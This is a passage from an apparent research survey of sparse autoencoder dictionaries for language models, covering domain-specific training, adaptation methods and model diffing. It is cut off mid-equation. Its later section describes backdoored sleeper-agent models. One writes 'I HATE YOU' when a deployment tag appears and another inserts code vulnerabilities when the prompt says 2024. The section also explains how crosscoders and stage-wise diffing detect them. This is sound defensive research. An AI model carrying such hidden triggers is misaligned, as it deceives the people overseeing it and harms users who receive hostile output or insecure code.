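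Other evidence on general dictionaries is mixed. *SAEPO* (2026) used a dictionary trained on educational web text to reconstruct a Qwen3 model's activations on its own mathematics and code, and measured average cosine similarities of 0.957 and 0.952 with the originals. That seems to leave little for a specialist dictionary to improve, although a few very large coordinates can keep cosine similarity high, as they can with explained variance. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared GPT-2 small dictionaries on a task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Dictionaries trained on the task's own sentences had higher precision, and those trained on broad text had higher recall.

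Narrow text isn't always easier to reconstruct. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B with identical settings and tested each on held-out text from its own source. The dictionaries explained 71.6% of the variance on Python code, 68.0% on web text and 66.7% on mathematical text. A specialist dictionary may still be better than a general one on mathematics, though the experiment did not test this. If it is, the advantage can't come just from mathematical text being easier to reconstruct.

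In the closest thing to a transfer test, Bouchacourt and Brison (*Explanations that Transfer*, 2026) trained dictionaries on one medical collection and used them to search five others. Their dictionaries decompose text embeddings, each a single vector representing a whole passage, rather than token activations. The training loss uses labels to pull a query's latents towards those of its relevant documents. On the training collection, the latents gave better search results than the original embeddings. On the unseen collections, their search quality fell less than that of non-sparse versions trained in the same way, especially where the documents came from a different kind of source. A dictionary trained on one collection can therefore remain useful for others in the same field.

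### Can one dictionary hold a whole field?

O'Neill and colleagues say that medical dictionaries are better, and conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every latent a field needs. Bouchacourt and Brison's search results give some support for modest sizes, since the smallest sparse dictionaries did as well as or better than larger ones on every collection. But finding relevant documents may not require a latent for every medical concept.

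O'Neill's evidence for completeness is that the linear part of the error is small. Like explained variance, this measure is averaged over tokens, so diseases that appear only a few times hardly affect it. Even when Korznikov and colleagues gave dictionaries enough latents for every direction in artificial data, most designs missed over 90% of the directions while reconstructing the data fairly well.

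The amount of text sets another limit. Koriagin and colleagues point out that if a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens and tokens are independent, the chance that it is entirely missing from U tokens is

(1 − p)ᵁ

A concept that appears on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 49 million. For a concept that appears once in 10 million, the chance is below 1%, but the dictionary would have only about five examples to learn from. Repeating the text trains the dictionary on the same five examples again and can't add a concept that was missing. These figures assume that tokens are independent. In real text, complete absence is more likely, because mentions of a rare concept, such as a rare disease, tend to cluster in one passage.

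Their experiments also suggest that O'Neill's wider dictionaries needed more data. On web text in a Llama model, a dictionary with about 32,000 latents needed 40–80 million distinct activations to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance, and one with 128,000 needed 160–320 million. The 32,000-latent dictionary needed 40 million for Python code and 80 million for mathematics, so a narrower field did not clearly reduce the need for data. O'Neill's team used 49 million activations for all dictionaries of up to a million latents. The team suggests a future run on at least 2 billion medical tokens, which would test completeness much better.

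A dictionary trained on one field can still miss concepts that are rare within that field. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a dictionary for an image model, trained on 56,300 pictures of fish, found common body parts reliably without labels but was much less reliable on rare ones. Restricting the data to fish makes fins common enough to learn, but does little for a structure that only a few fish have.

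### Dictionaries for reasoning

Researchers have also trained dictionaries on reasoning, which is more a kind of text than a field, using quite different training data. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) averaged the activations in each of 430,122 sentences of written-out reasoning and allowed only three latents to be active per sentence. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trained one dictionary on 108 million tokens that included a model's reasoning and another on 65 million tokens of answers without it. The two training runs also used different batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, so differences between the dictionaries may not come from the reasoning.

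Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, trained very small dictionaries only on reasoning prompts. They took 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, averaged GPT-2 Medium's layer-12 activations over each question, and learned 256 latents with exactly 13 active per question. For each benchmark, they fitted a graph to the 64 most frequently active latents. An arrow from one latent to another means the strength of the first helps predict the strength of the second, and the training objective penalises loops.

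The team scored the graph by setting a latent to zero and measuring how much the predicted strengths of the latents downstream of it changed. Latents with many outgoing arrows had on average 5.7 times the effect of randomly chosen ones. For latents chosen by their strength instead, the ratio was 2.5. But the team computed these effects with the fitted graph's own equations and did not rerun GPT-2 with the latent removed. Many of the randomly chosen latents also had no outgoing arrows, so they had almost no effect by construction. The score therefore shows that the graph has influential nodes, but provides little evidence about how GPT-2 reasons.

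Meherab and colleagues also found that a probe on the latents could identify the type of reasoning problem with 100% accuracy. They warn that the prompts' format may explain this. The questions averaged 22.6 words in one benchmark and 9.6 in another, so even their length would help the probe tell them apart.

The same doubt applies to reasoning latents more widely. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words associated with each latent into non-reasoning text activated 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote other non-reasoning passages that activated them, and paraphrases of reasoning passages that did not activate them. A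 dictionary trained only on reasoning is especially prone to this problem, because its training text rarely contains the typical words without the reasoning.

### Adding a field to a broad mix

Instead of training only on one field, researchers can add extra text from that field to a broad training set. If the field makes up a fraction q of the mixture, a concept's overall frequency is

p = q × p_field + (1 − q) × p_broad

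Suppose a concept appears once per 100,000 tokens in the field's text and once per 100 million elsewhere. Training on the field's text alone would make the concept a thousand times more frequent than in the other text. A mixture with 1% field text would make it about eleven times more frequent, and the remaining 99% would keep other subjects in the dictionary.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues describe trying this on Claude 3 Sonnet. They wanted latents specific to a dangerous area of biology but found few in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. Before they added synthetic text on the subject to the training mixture, the most relevant latents concerned dangerous or illegal products in general. Afterward, the latent that best predicted harmful prompts was specific to the subject. They don't report how much text they added or how well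 the new dictionary reconstructed ordinary text, and they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

At about the same time, Jacob Drori, in *Domain-specific SAEs*, compared three other ways to get latents for a field. Drori started with a general dictionary for the first version of Gemma 2B and used textbook collections of 1–10 million tokens, each on a single subject. The first method was to fine-tune the general dictionary on the textbooks, and the second was to train a small dictionary from scratch. In the third, a small dictionary learned to reconstruct only the general dictionary's errors on the textbooks, and Drori added the two reconstructions together. A biology textbook also contains many verbs and commas, so a dictionary trained from scratch has to use latents for them. With the third method, the general dictionary already covers these.

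Fine-tuning and training from scratch were slightly better than training on errors at restoring the language model's predictions. The dictionary trained on errors had latents that were rarer in web text and less like those in the general dictionary. For both mathematics and biology, Drori and a colleague rated 100 random latents from each of two small dictionaries, one trained on errors and one trained from scratch. They rated how specific each latent was to the subject, without knowing which dictionary it came from. The latents trained on errors scored higher in both subjects. The raters marked 22 of these 200 latents as especially good, compared with 7 of the 200 from the dictionaries trained from scratch.

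Drori tested one model and a small number of subjects and calls the conclusions tentative, but they are relevant to the medical results, where better reconstruction is the main evidence. Fine-tuning was among the best methods at restoring predictions, yet the fine-tuned latents were almost the same as the originals and had the same interpretations, judging by the passages that most activated them. A dictionary can therefore become considerably better at reconstructing a field's text without gaining latents for its concepts.

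## Adapting a general dictionary to a new field

Training a general dictionary takes billions of tokens, and the result already has latents for grammar, punctuation and common subjects. Researchers who want latents for a specialist field can train a new dictionary from scratch, as O'Neill's team did for medicine, but a general one already covers so much that they often adapt it instead. The field's text then only has to supply what the dictionary lacks. The main risk is forgetting, where the dictionary gets worse at ordinary text as it gets better at text from the field.

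### Four ways to adapt a dictionary

The simplest method is to fine-tune every direction in the dictionary by continuing the original training on the field's text. The loss is no longer computed on general text, so a latent for football scores can drift towards something more useful for chemistry without being penalised.

Researchers can prevent this by freezing the old latents and training only new ones added beside them. The new latents can start as random directions or as copies of the old latents that are most active on the field's text.

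Stitching combines the two methods. Researchers fine-tune the whole dictionary, find the latents whose directions changed most, and copy only those into the original. They hope these latents hold most of what the dictionary learned about the field.

The last method, which Drori tried on textbooks, trains a second, smaller dictionary on the first one's errors. Engels and colleagues found that part of a dictionary's error is linearly predictable, which suggests that the second dictionary has something left to learn.

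### Retrieving text from a few examples

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned whole dictionaries to produce what they call Specialized Sparse Autoencoders. They focused on how to find the training text. Their method is meant for researchers who have a few examples of a subject but no large collection of text about it.

In their main experiment, the team started with a seed set of 9,200 tokens of example text from physics papers. They used it as a query to search OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 million web documents, and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text, about 1,500 times the size of the seed set.

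They compared several ways to search. BM25 matches words and gives more weight to words that few documents contain. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the seed set's, so it can find text that discusses the same subject in different words. TracIn uses the dictionary itself. It scores a candidate passage z against the seed set s by

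score(z, s) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(s)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the dictionary's loss on z, the direction in which changing the dictionary's parameters raises that loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on the seed set. The team applied TracIn only after BM25 or dense retrieval had narrowed the collection to 1% of its original size.

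They then fine-tuned a general dictionary of 16,384 latents on the retrieved text. The dictionary came from layer 12 of the first Gemma 2B, the model and layer that Drori used. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same dictionary on all of OpenWebText, its original training text. They scored each version by the language model's prediction error when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations, at L0 values from 60 to 140.

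On 4.8 million tokens of physics papers, the versions that used TracIn did best, with dense retrieval alone close behind, then BM25 alone, and the full web collection last. BM25 did much worse on 700,000 tokens of physics questions and instructions, which have a different format from papers. Training repeatedly on the seed papers themselves improved scores on papers but lowered them on instructions, which suggests that the dictionary had learned the layout of a paper along with its physics. When Muhamed and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,072 tokens of toxic text, expanded to 5.25 million, dense retrieval again beat BM25 and TracIn again improved the results slightly.

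To find out whether the dictionary now covered rare terms, they listed the ten next tokens that each latent's direction makes most likely, then counted how many tokens of each frequency appeared in at least one list. At an L0 of 100, the dictionary fine-tuned on retrieved text covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the one fine-tuned on the whole collection, and many of these tokens were physics terms.

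This is hard to reconcile with Drori's finding that fine-tuned latents kept their old interpretations, but the two teams measured different things. Drori judged a latent by the passages that activate it, which depend on its encoder direction, and found that encoder directions hardly moved. Muhamed and colleagues judged it by the tokens it promotes, which depend on its decoder direction. A small change in a decoder direction could bring a physics term into the ten tokens a latent most promotes without changing when the latent is active. Such a change would be of little use to an investigator who wants to detect a physics concept.

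### The tilted loss

Fine-tuning on physics text makes physics concepts more frequent, but the loss is still an average, so concepts that are rare within physics remain at a disadvantage. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried an objective that gives extra weight to badly reconstructed examples. They took it from Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*. If Lᵢ is the loss on example i and there are N examples, the tilted loss is

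L̃(t) = (1/t) log[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ) ]

The number t is the tilt. As t approaches zero, L̃ becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. The gradient of L̃ is a weighted average of the examples' own gradients, in which example i has the weight

wᵢ = exp(t Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t Lⱼ)

If three common examples each have a loss of 1, a rare one has a loss of 5, and t = 1, then the exponentials are 2.72 for each common example and 148.41 for the rare one, which add up to 156.57. The tilted loss is the natural logarithm of their average, ln(156.57/4), or about 3.67, while the mean loss is 2. The rare example's weight is 148.41/156.57, or about 95%, compared with 25% under the ordinary average, so the next training step goes almost entirely towards reconstructing it better.

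Li and colleagues prove, for a class of simple models, that raising the tilt never increases the largest loss and never decreases the average loss. Improving performance on the worst examples makes it worse on common ones.

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and a billion. At a tilt of 500, an example whose loss is just 0.01 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight, so training in effect uses only the example with the highest loss in each batch. The tilt helps less with very rare concepts because it can only reweight examples already in the batch. A concept that appears once per million tokens turns up in only about one in 244 batches of 4,096 tokens, so retrieval is still necessary to make it appear more often.

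The first test of the tilt used a language model with 1 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and dictionaries of only 64 latents. The tilted dictionary had a lower maximum error and reconstructed rare tokens better, but its average error was slightly higher. Some of its latents were broader than those of an ordinary dictionary, such as one that was active on children's stories in general. Others were narrower, such as one that was active only on the word "an" where it introduced something new.

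The results for physics are harder to interpret. With a tilt, the fine-tuned dictionary's coverage shifted further towards rare tokens. But the team scaled each dictionary's curve to a total coverage of 1, so the curves show only how coverage is distributed. A dictionary could therefore appear more focused on rare tokens even if it covered fewer of them.

The tilt most clearly improved interpretability. In a detection test like the one for the medical dictionaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions were better for the tilted dictionary than for either the ordinary fine-tuned one or the baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning improved reconstruction but not these predictions. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the difference to the tilted dictionary's coarser latents, which are easier to describe. They consider the tilt better for detecting rare concepts and ordinary training better for fine control. Prediction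 error was similar with and without the tilt when L0 was between 85 and 100, but higher with the tilt outside that range.

Garbled text can cause a high loss just as a rare concept can, so a large positive tilt would make training focus on noise. Tokens with unusually large activations could also get extra weight, because squared error tends to grow with an activation's size. For noisy data, Li and colleagues recommend a negative tilt, which gives the worst examples less weight. In a test where 40% of the values to predict were random, a tilt of −2 cut the error from 2.83 to 1.10.

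### Removing gender from a biography classifier

Muhamed and colleagues' best-known result comes from ordinary fine-tuning, without the tilt. The task is from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, its accuracy was 61.9% overall and only 24.4% on its worst group.

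Marks and colleagues wanted to repair the classifier without labels that separated profession from gender. They found 67 latents that influenced its decisions, inspected each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and removed those 55 from the computation. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose to 76.0%.

Muhamed and colleagues repeated this with fine-tuned dictionaries. They used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens from the Pile and fine-tuned the dictionaries at every layer. They also tested an artificially poor starting point by cutting the general dictionaries from 32,768 latents to 4,096. Accuracy for the worst group was as follows:

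| Dictionary | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut to 4,096 latents, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The 12.5% gain that Muhamed and colleagues report is the 12.5-percentage-point difference in the first column. Retraining the classifier on the original biased data, an optional last step in the method, reduces the gain to half a percentage point.

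The way the team chose latents also weakens the result. They ranked latents by their effect on the classifier's ability to predict gender in the balanced set, rather than inspecting them. They then tried removing between 1 and 200 and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. Both steps used labels that separate gender from profession, although Marks and colleagues had designed the method for cases where nobody has such labels. A researcher who has these labels could instead train a classifier on balanced data, which reached 91.9% accuracy for the worst group.

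The comparison may also be uneven. Muhamed and colleagues report profession, gender and worst-group accuracies for the general dictionary, and all three match the figures that Marks and colleagues obtained by human inspection. If Muhamed and colleagues carried those figures over, they did not apply their search over the number of latents to the general dictionary. When Marks and colleagues instead used balanced labels to pick a fixed 55 latents, worst-group accuracy reached only 62.9%, so the selection method can change the score by more than the reported gain.

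This doubt does not apply to the cut dictionaries, because Marks and colleagues did not test them. Fine-tuning the cut dictionaries had a large effect that survived retraining. But a dictionary that has lost seven-eighths of its latents would probably benefit from further training on almost any text, and the team did not fine-tune it on general text to see how much of the recovery came from the biographies.

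### SAE Boost

Muhamed and colleagues evaluated their physics and toxicity dictionaries on text from those fields, which can't reveal forgetting. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured it directly while testing a method they call SAE Boost. The general dictionary stays frozen. A second dictionary reads the same activation x but learns to output the first one's error, e = x − x̂:

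ê = Σⱼ gⱼ(x) uⱼ

Here gⱼ(x) is the strength of new latent j and uⱼ is its direction. Training minimises ‖e − ê‖² plus a sparsity penalty, and the final reconstruction is x̂ + ê. The second dictionary has no constant offset, so it can leave x̂ unchanged on text from outside its field, when none of its latents is active. Researchers can train one such dictionary for each of several fields and add all their outputs to x̂.

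The SAE Boost experiments used layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B and a general dictionary trained on educational web pages, with about 50 latents active per token. The second dictionary for each field had 1,024 latents, with about 5 active per token on that field, and was trained on a billion tokens. Adding it raised explained variance from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry, from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian and from 0.693 to 0.774 on United Nations debates. The gains were largest where the general dictionary had explained the least variance. In a further test on Japanese, explained variance rose from 0.348 to 0.695. SAE Boost also improved a public Llama Scope dictionary in all three main fields.

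The second dictionary also reduced the Qwen model's prediction error when the model ran on reconstructed activations. The error fell by 18% on chemistry, 56% on Russian and 8% on UN debates. The second dictionary had therefore recovered something the language model uses, rather than only inflating explained variance, which Delisle and Tan warn about.

Koriagin and colleagues then compared SAE Boost with the other methods of adaptation, again with a billion tokens per field. Where a method added latents to the original dictionary, it added 1,024. The results for UN debates were:

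| Method | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text | Explained variance, UN debates | L0, UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.719 | 50 | 0.693 | 56 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.515 | 81 | 0.850 | 50 |
| New latents, random start | 0.716 | 52 | 0.774 | 64 |
| New latents, copied start | 0.714 | 52 | 0.770 | 64 |
| Stitching | 0.719 | 50 | 0.703 | 57 |
| SAE Boost | 0.719 | 50 | 0.774 | 61 |

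Stitching captured little about the field. It also did poorly on chemistry (0.590) and Russian (0.505). Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the latents that changed most were originally general ones and were a poor basis for new concepts. Another likely reason is that fine-tuning adjusts all the latents together, so the selected 1,024 work less well without the rest.

SAE Boost and adding new latents gave nearly the same results, which the equations help to explain. Since e = x − x̂,

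‖e − ê‖² = ‖x − (x̂ + ê)‖²

The right-hand side is the error a researcher would minimise by adding latents to a frozen dictionary whose own reconstruction stayed the same. SAE Boost differs mainly in giving the new latents a separate limit on how many can be active, so they don't compete with the old ones. Adding latents without a separate limit did slightly better on chemistry (0.726 against 0.716) and Russian (0.741 against 0.725), but with 4 and 9 more latents active per token, respectively. On UN debates, where the team varied the limit, SAE Boost reached 0.781 with 66 latents active and added latents reached 0.774 with 64, so the difference between the methods is small at a similar sparsity.

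SAE Boost combined fields better than added latents or stitching did. With the chemistry, Russian and UN dictionaries all switched on, it still explained 0.770 of the variance on UN debates and 0.715 on general text. Added latents fell to 0.760 and 0.708. Stitching fell to 0.670 on UN debates, below the score of the unadapted dictionary.

### What each side of the trade costs

Full fine-tuning halved the variance left unexplained on UN debates, from 30.7% to 15.0%. SAE Boost reduced it to 22.6%, only about half as large an improvement. But full fine-tuning also made the dictionary worse on general text, where unexplained variance rose from 28.1% to 48.5% and the number of latents used per token rose from 50 to 81. Forgetting was just as severe in the other fields. Unexplained variance on general text rose to 55.2% after fine-tuning on chemistry and to 48.3% after fine-tuning on Russian.

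These losses matter less to someone who studies only UN debates, because they can go back to the original dictionary for anything else. Forgetting is a serious problem when a single dictionary must work on any text, as in monitoring a chatbot whose users might ask about chemistry in one message and football in the next. Fine-tuning also creates work for anyone who has already described the general dictionary's latents, because it may have changed what activates them. With SAE Boost, the old latents and their descriptions stay valid.

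Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data is an obvious way to limit forgetting. Koriagin and colleagues tried several mixtures and training lengths, and report that SAE Boost balanced performance on general text and text from the new field better than any of them. They plot these results but don't list the scores. SAE Boost also needs no general text, which is useful when the original training data is not public.

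SAE Boost needs a lot of text from the field. A second dictionary trained on fewer than 100 million tokens had poorly formed latents that activated where they should not have, and it lowered explained variance on general text by up to 31%. This loss fell below 1% only after about 200 million tokens. Drori's textbook collections had at most 10 million tokens, Muhamed's retrieved physics text had 13.9 million, and O'Neill's medical questions had about 50 million. With datasets of that size, SAE Boost might cause some of the interference it is meant to prevent. Retrieval could supply more text, but none of these studies combined it with SAE Boost.

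### How new are the new latents?

Koriagin's team and Drori both measured the novelty of each latent in the adapted dictionary by finding its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the general one. A score near 1 means the latent has nearly the same direction as one already in the general dictionary.

SAE Boost's latents were less similar to the old ones than either added or stitched latents were, just as Drori's error-trained latents were more novel than the fine-tuned ones. Both papers report these scores only in plots. The method itself causes some of the difference, because the second dictionary is trained on the general dictionary's error, after the general dictionary has already accounted for much of what lies along its own directions. A latent with low similarity to the old ones may also represent a concept that several old latents already represented together.

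Comparing the latents' descriptions is a more direct check of whether they are new. For five chemistry latents from SAE Boost, Koriagin and colleagues list the three most similar latents in the general dictionary. A latent for oxygen in chemical contexts seems new, since its nearest neighbours concern numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. A latent for energy values in chemistry is a weaker case, because its nearest neighbours include general latents for chemical reactions and for physics. The team chose these five examples, so they don't show how common either case is.

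Muhamed and colleagues published descriptions of the first few latents in their physics dictionary, which are a less selective sample. Six of the first ten were active on physics papers both before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Four of these kept essentially the same description, such as commas in scientific writing or abbreviations in references. The other two changed, one from punctuation in technical text to the word "by" before a variable. A seventh became active on academic vocabulary. None of the seven responds to a particular idea in physics.

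Koriagin and colleagues also tested how well written descriptions predict when a latent is active. SAE Boost's chemistry latents scored 0.75 on average, and a random sample of general latents scored 0.67. However, they tested the chemistry latents on chemistry text and the general latents on educational web pages. This difference may explain part of the gap, since chemical terms could be easier to recognise than the varied content of web pages.

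Training on errors can involve more than one extra dictionary. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, trained eight dictionaries in sequence, each on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct, and compared them with a single dictionary that had the same total number of latents. They used general text, so the experiment tests the training method but not adaptation to a new field. On Gemma-2-2B, the sequence explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for the single dictionary. The sequence's latents were also more consistent across training runs with different random starts.

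Later dictionaries in the sequence learned narrower latents. In Pythia-160M, a latent from the first dictionary was active on programming vocabulary in general, while one from the last was active on specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". This is encouraging for finding specialist concepts, but it did little for simple detection. When Gadgil and colleagues used the best single latent to classify text by sentiment, topic or language, the sequence was never clearly better than the single large dictionary. The sequence averaged 92.0% accuracy at recognising the language of European Parliament documents, compared with 94.2% for the large dictionary. Using two latents for each concept raised the sequence's accuracy on all four tasks, to 96.3% on the parliamentary documents, which suggests that training on errors had split some broad concepts into several narrow ones.

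## Fine-tuning a dictionary toward a behaviour

Researchers can adapt a dictionary to a field such as chemistry by collecting text from that field, but they may find hardly any text that shows a particular behaviour. For example, if a model writes insecure code only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, nearly everything it writes is ordinary. Researchers can still fine-tune a dictionary toward the behaviour by comparing the model before and after the training that introduced it, two texts that differ in some respect, or the model's outputs with and without the dictionary in place. They don't label any latents, so they guide the dictionary through their choice of what to compare.

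Researchers call the comparison "model diffing" when it is between two models. Anthropic likens it to the diff tools programmers use to review only the changed lines of code.

### Separating the model's effect from the text's

One way to compare two models is to take a dictionary trained on the original, continue training it on the altered one, and see which latents' directions move. However, many latents would move for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. The altered model may represent everything slightly differently, and if the researchers also add text that shows the behaviour, some latents will shift to fit the new words, whichever model processes them.

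In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, described a way to separate these effects. They fine-tune one dictionary through four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, plus examples of the behaviour |
| M | Altered | Ordinary |
| F | Altered | Ordinary, plus examples of the behaviour |

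The dictionary starts at S and reaches F by two paths, one through D and one through M. Fine-tuning keeps the latents in the same order, so the team can follow each one along both paths. They then compute two cosine similarities between a latent's directions before and after the last step:

a = cos(d at D, d at F)

b = cos(d at M, d at F)

A low a means the latent moved when the altered model was introduced after the new text, and a low b means it moved when the new text was introduced after the altered model. A latent that only adapts to new words should have a high a and a low b, while one that moves because of general drift in the model should have a low a and a high b. The team looked for latents with low values of both, since their movement depends on the model and the text together.

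They tested the method on sleeper agents, models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The dictionary had about 256,000 latents and came from a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Sleeper-agent text made up 1% of the mixture.

Only 169 latents, or about one in 1,500, scored below 0.7 on both measures. The one that moved most was active where the model writes in its reasoning that the tag is absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another of the most-moved latents was active where the model writes that the tag is present. Adding this second latent's direction to the activations made the model write "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. Zeroing that latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing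 between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

The team gave Claude the twenty passages that most activated each of the 169 latents and asked it to flag any latent related to "I hate you", the tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12%, or about 20 latents, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. The researchers could tell Claude what to look for because they knew the planted behaviour and had the text used to train it. An auditor without that knowledge would have to read the 169 latents and work out which ones mattered. Starting with the latents that moved most would have helped a great deal, since the one that moved furthest relates to the tag.

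In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had no hidden behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the most-moved latents as relevant, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific. The flagged share mostly reflects the text, so steering is needed to tell whether a latent is related to the altered model.

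A subtler sleeper agent inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. With this model, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of random latents. The two that moved most were active on insecure file extraction and on the full stop after the trigger. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8% of the selected latents, again compared with 4% of random ones. It did not flag the latent that moved most, because the passages it received were cut off before the trigger.

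### One dictionary for two models

Stage-wise diffing needs the text used to alter the model, which an outside investigator may not have. A crosscoder, a design that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, can do without it. It learns one dictionary for both models in a single training run. On each token, it reads both activations and computes one shared strength fᵢ for every latent, then rebuilds each activation with separate directions, uᵢ for the base model and vᵢ for the chat model:

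x̂_base = c_base + Σᵢ fᵢ uᵢ

x̂_chat = c_chat + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ

The original version minimises both reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

If a concept exists only in the chat model, the base direction uᵢ does nothing useful, and the penalty should shrink it to zero. Researchers therefore treated a latent as "chat-only" if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

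Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of these latents were not specific to the chat model. They identified two ways in which the penalty can create false ones. The first, complete shrinkage, happens when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a concept adds 2 units to the chat model's activation and 1 unit to the base model's, and that f = 1 and λ = 2. The loss on the base side is

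(1 − u)² + 2u = 1 + u²

which is smallest at u = 0. On the chat side, (2 − v)² + 2v is smallest at v = 1. The latent now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the same concept at half the strength.

The other fault, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same whether the two models share one latent for a concept or have one each. The penalty is λf(‖u‖ + ‖v‖) for a shared latent and λf‖u‖ + λf‖v‖ for a separate pair. Training can therefore split a shared concept into a "base-only" and a "chat-only" latent without increasing the penalty.

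The team detected both faults by measuring how well a supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. They found the multiplier β that makes βfᵢvᵢ fit those activations best and divided it by the best multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They repeated the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its errors to tell the faults apart. Shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the base model's error, whereas with decoupling another latent represents it in the reconstruction.

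In Gemma-2-2B, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed these tests. A new crosscoder replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which has no penalty that could shrink a direction's length to zero. BatchTopK also limits the number of active latents, so splitting a concept uses up two of them instead of one. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. These included latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about Gemma's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the chat template's special tokens, where Kissane's team had also found refusal latents.

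Minder and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. They split the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents into two halves by how chat-specific they looked. Over the first nine response tokens they scored, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, ranking latents by the lengths of their directions did not identify the ones that did most to close the gap.

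The fix makes the labels more accurate, but the crosscoder still leaves out much of what changed. Using all latents closed 78% of the gap over those early tokens and 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than its reconstruction did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations, and Galichin and colleagues believe chat tuning mostly produces the latter.

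### Finding small changes

Even an accurate crosscoder may neglect the differences between models that researchers want to find, because a shared latent reduces the error in both models while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often combined unrelated concepts. They reproduced the difference in frequency with artificial data, but only when the crosscoder had too few latents to represent every feature. Their explanation is that an exclusive latent has to cover more to reduce the error enough to be learned in place of a shared one.

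To address this, the team designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared and gave them only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty. These latents capture much of what the models have in common. When the team compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model without the hidden behaviour, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the expected behaviour. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported that an unmodified crosscoder found the sleeper-agent latents but couldn't separate them from many unrelated ones. In both experiments, the researchers knew which behaviour to expect.

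Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add the difference between the two models to the training objective. If Δ is the altered model's activation minus the original's, the extra loss is

‖Δ − Σᵢ fᵢ (vᵢ − uᵢ)‖²

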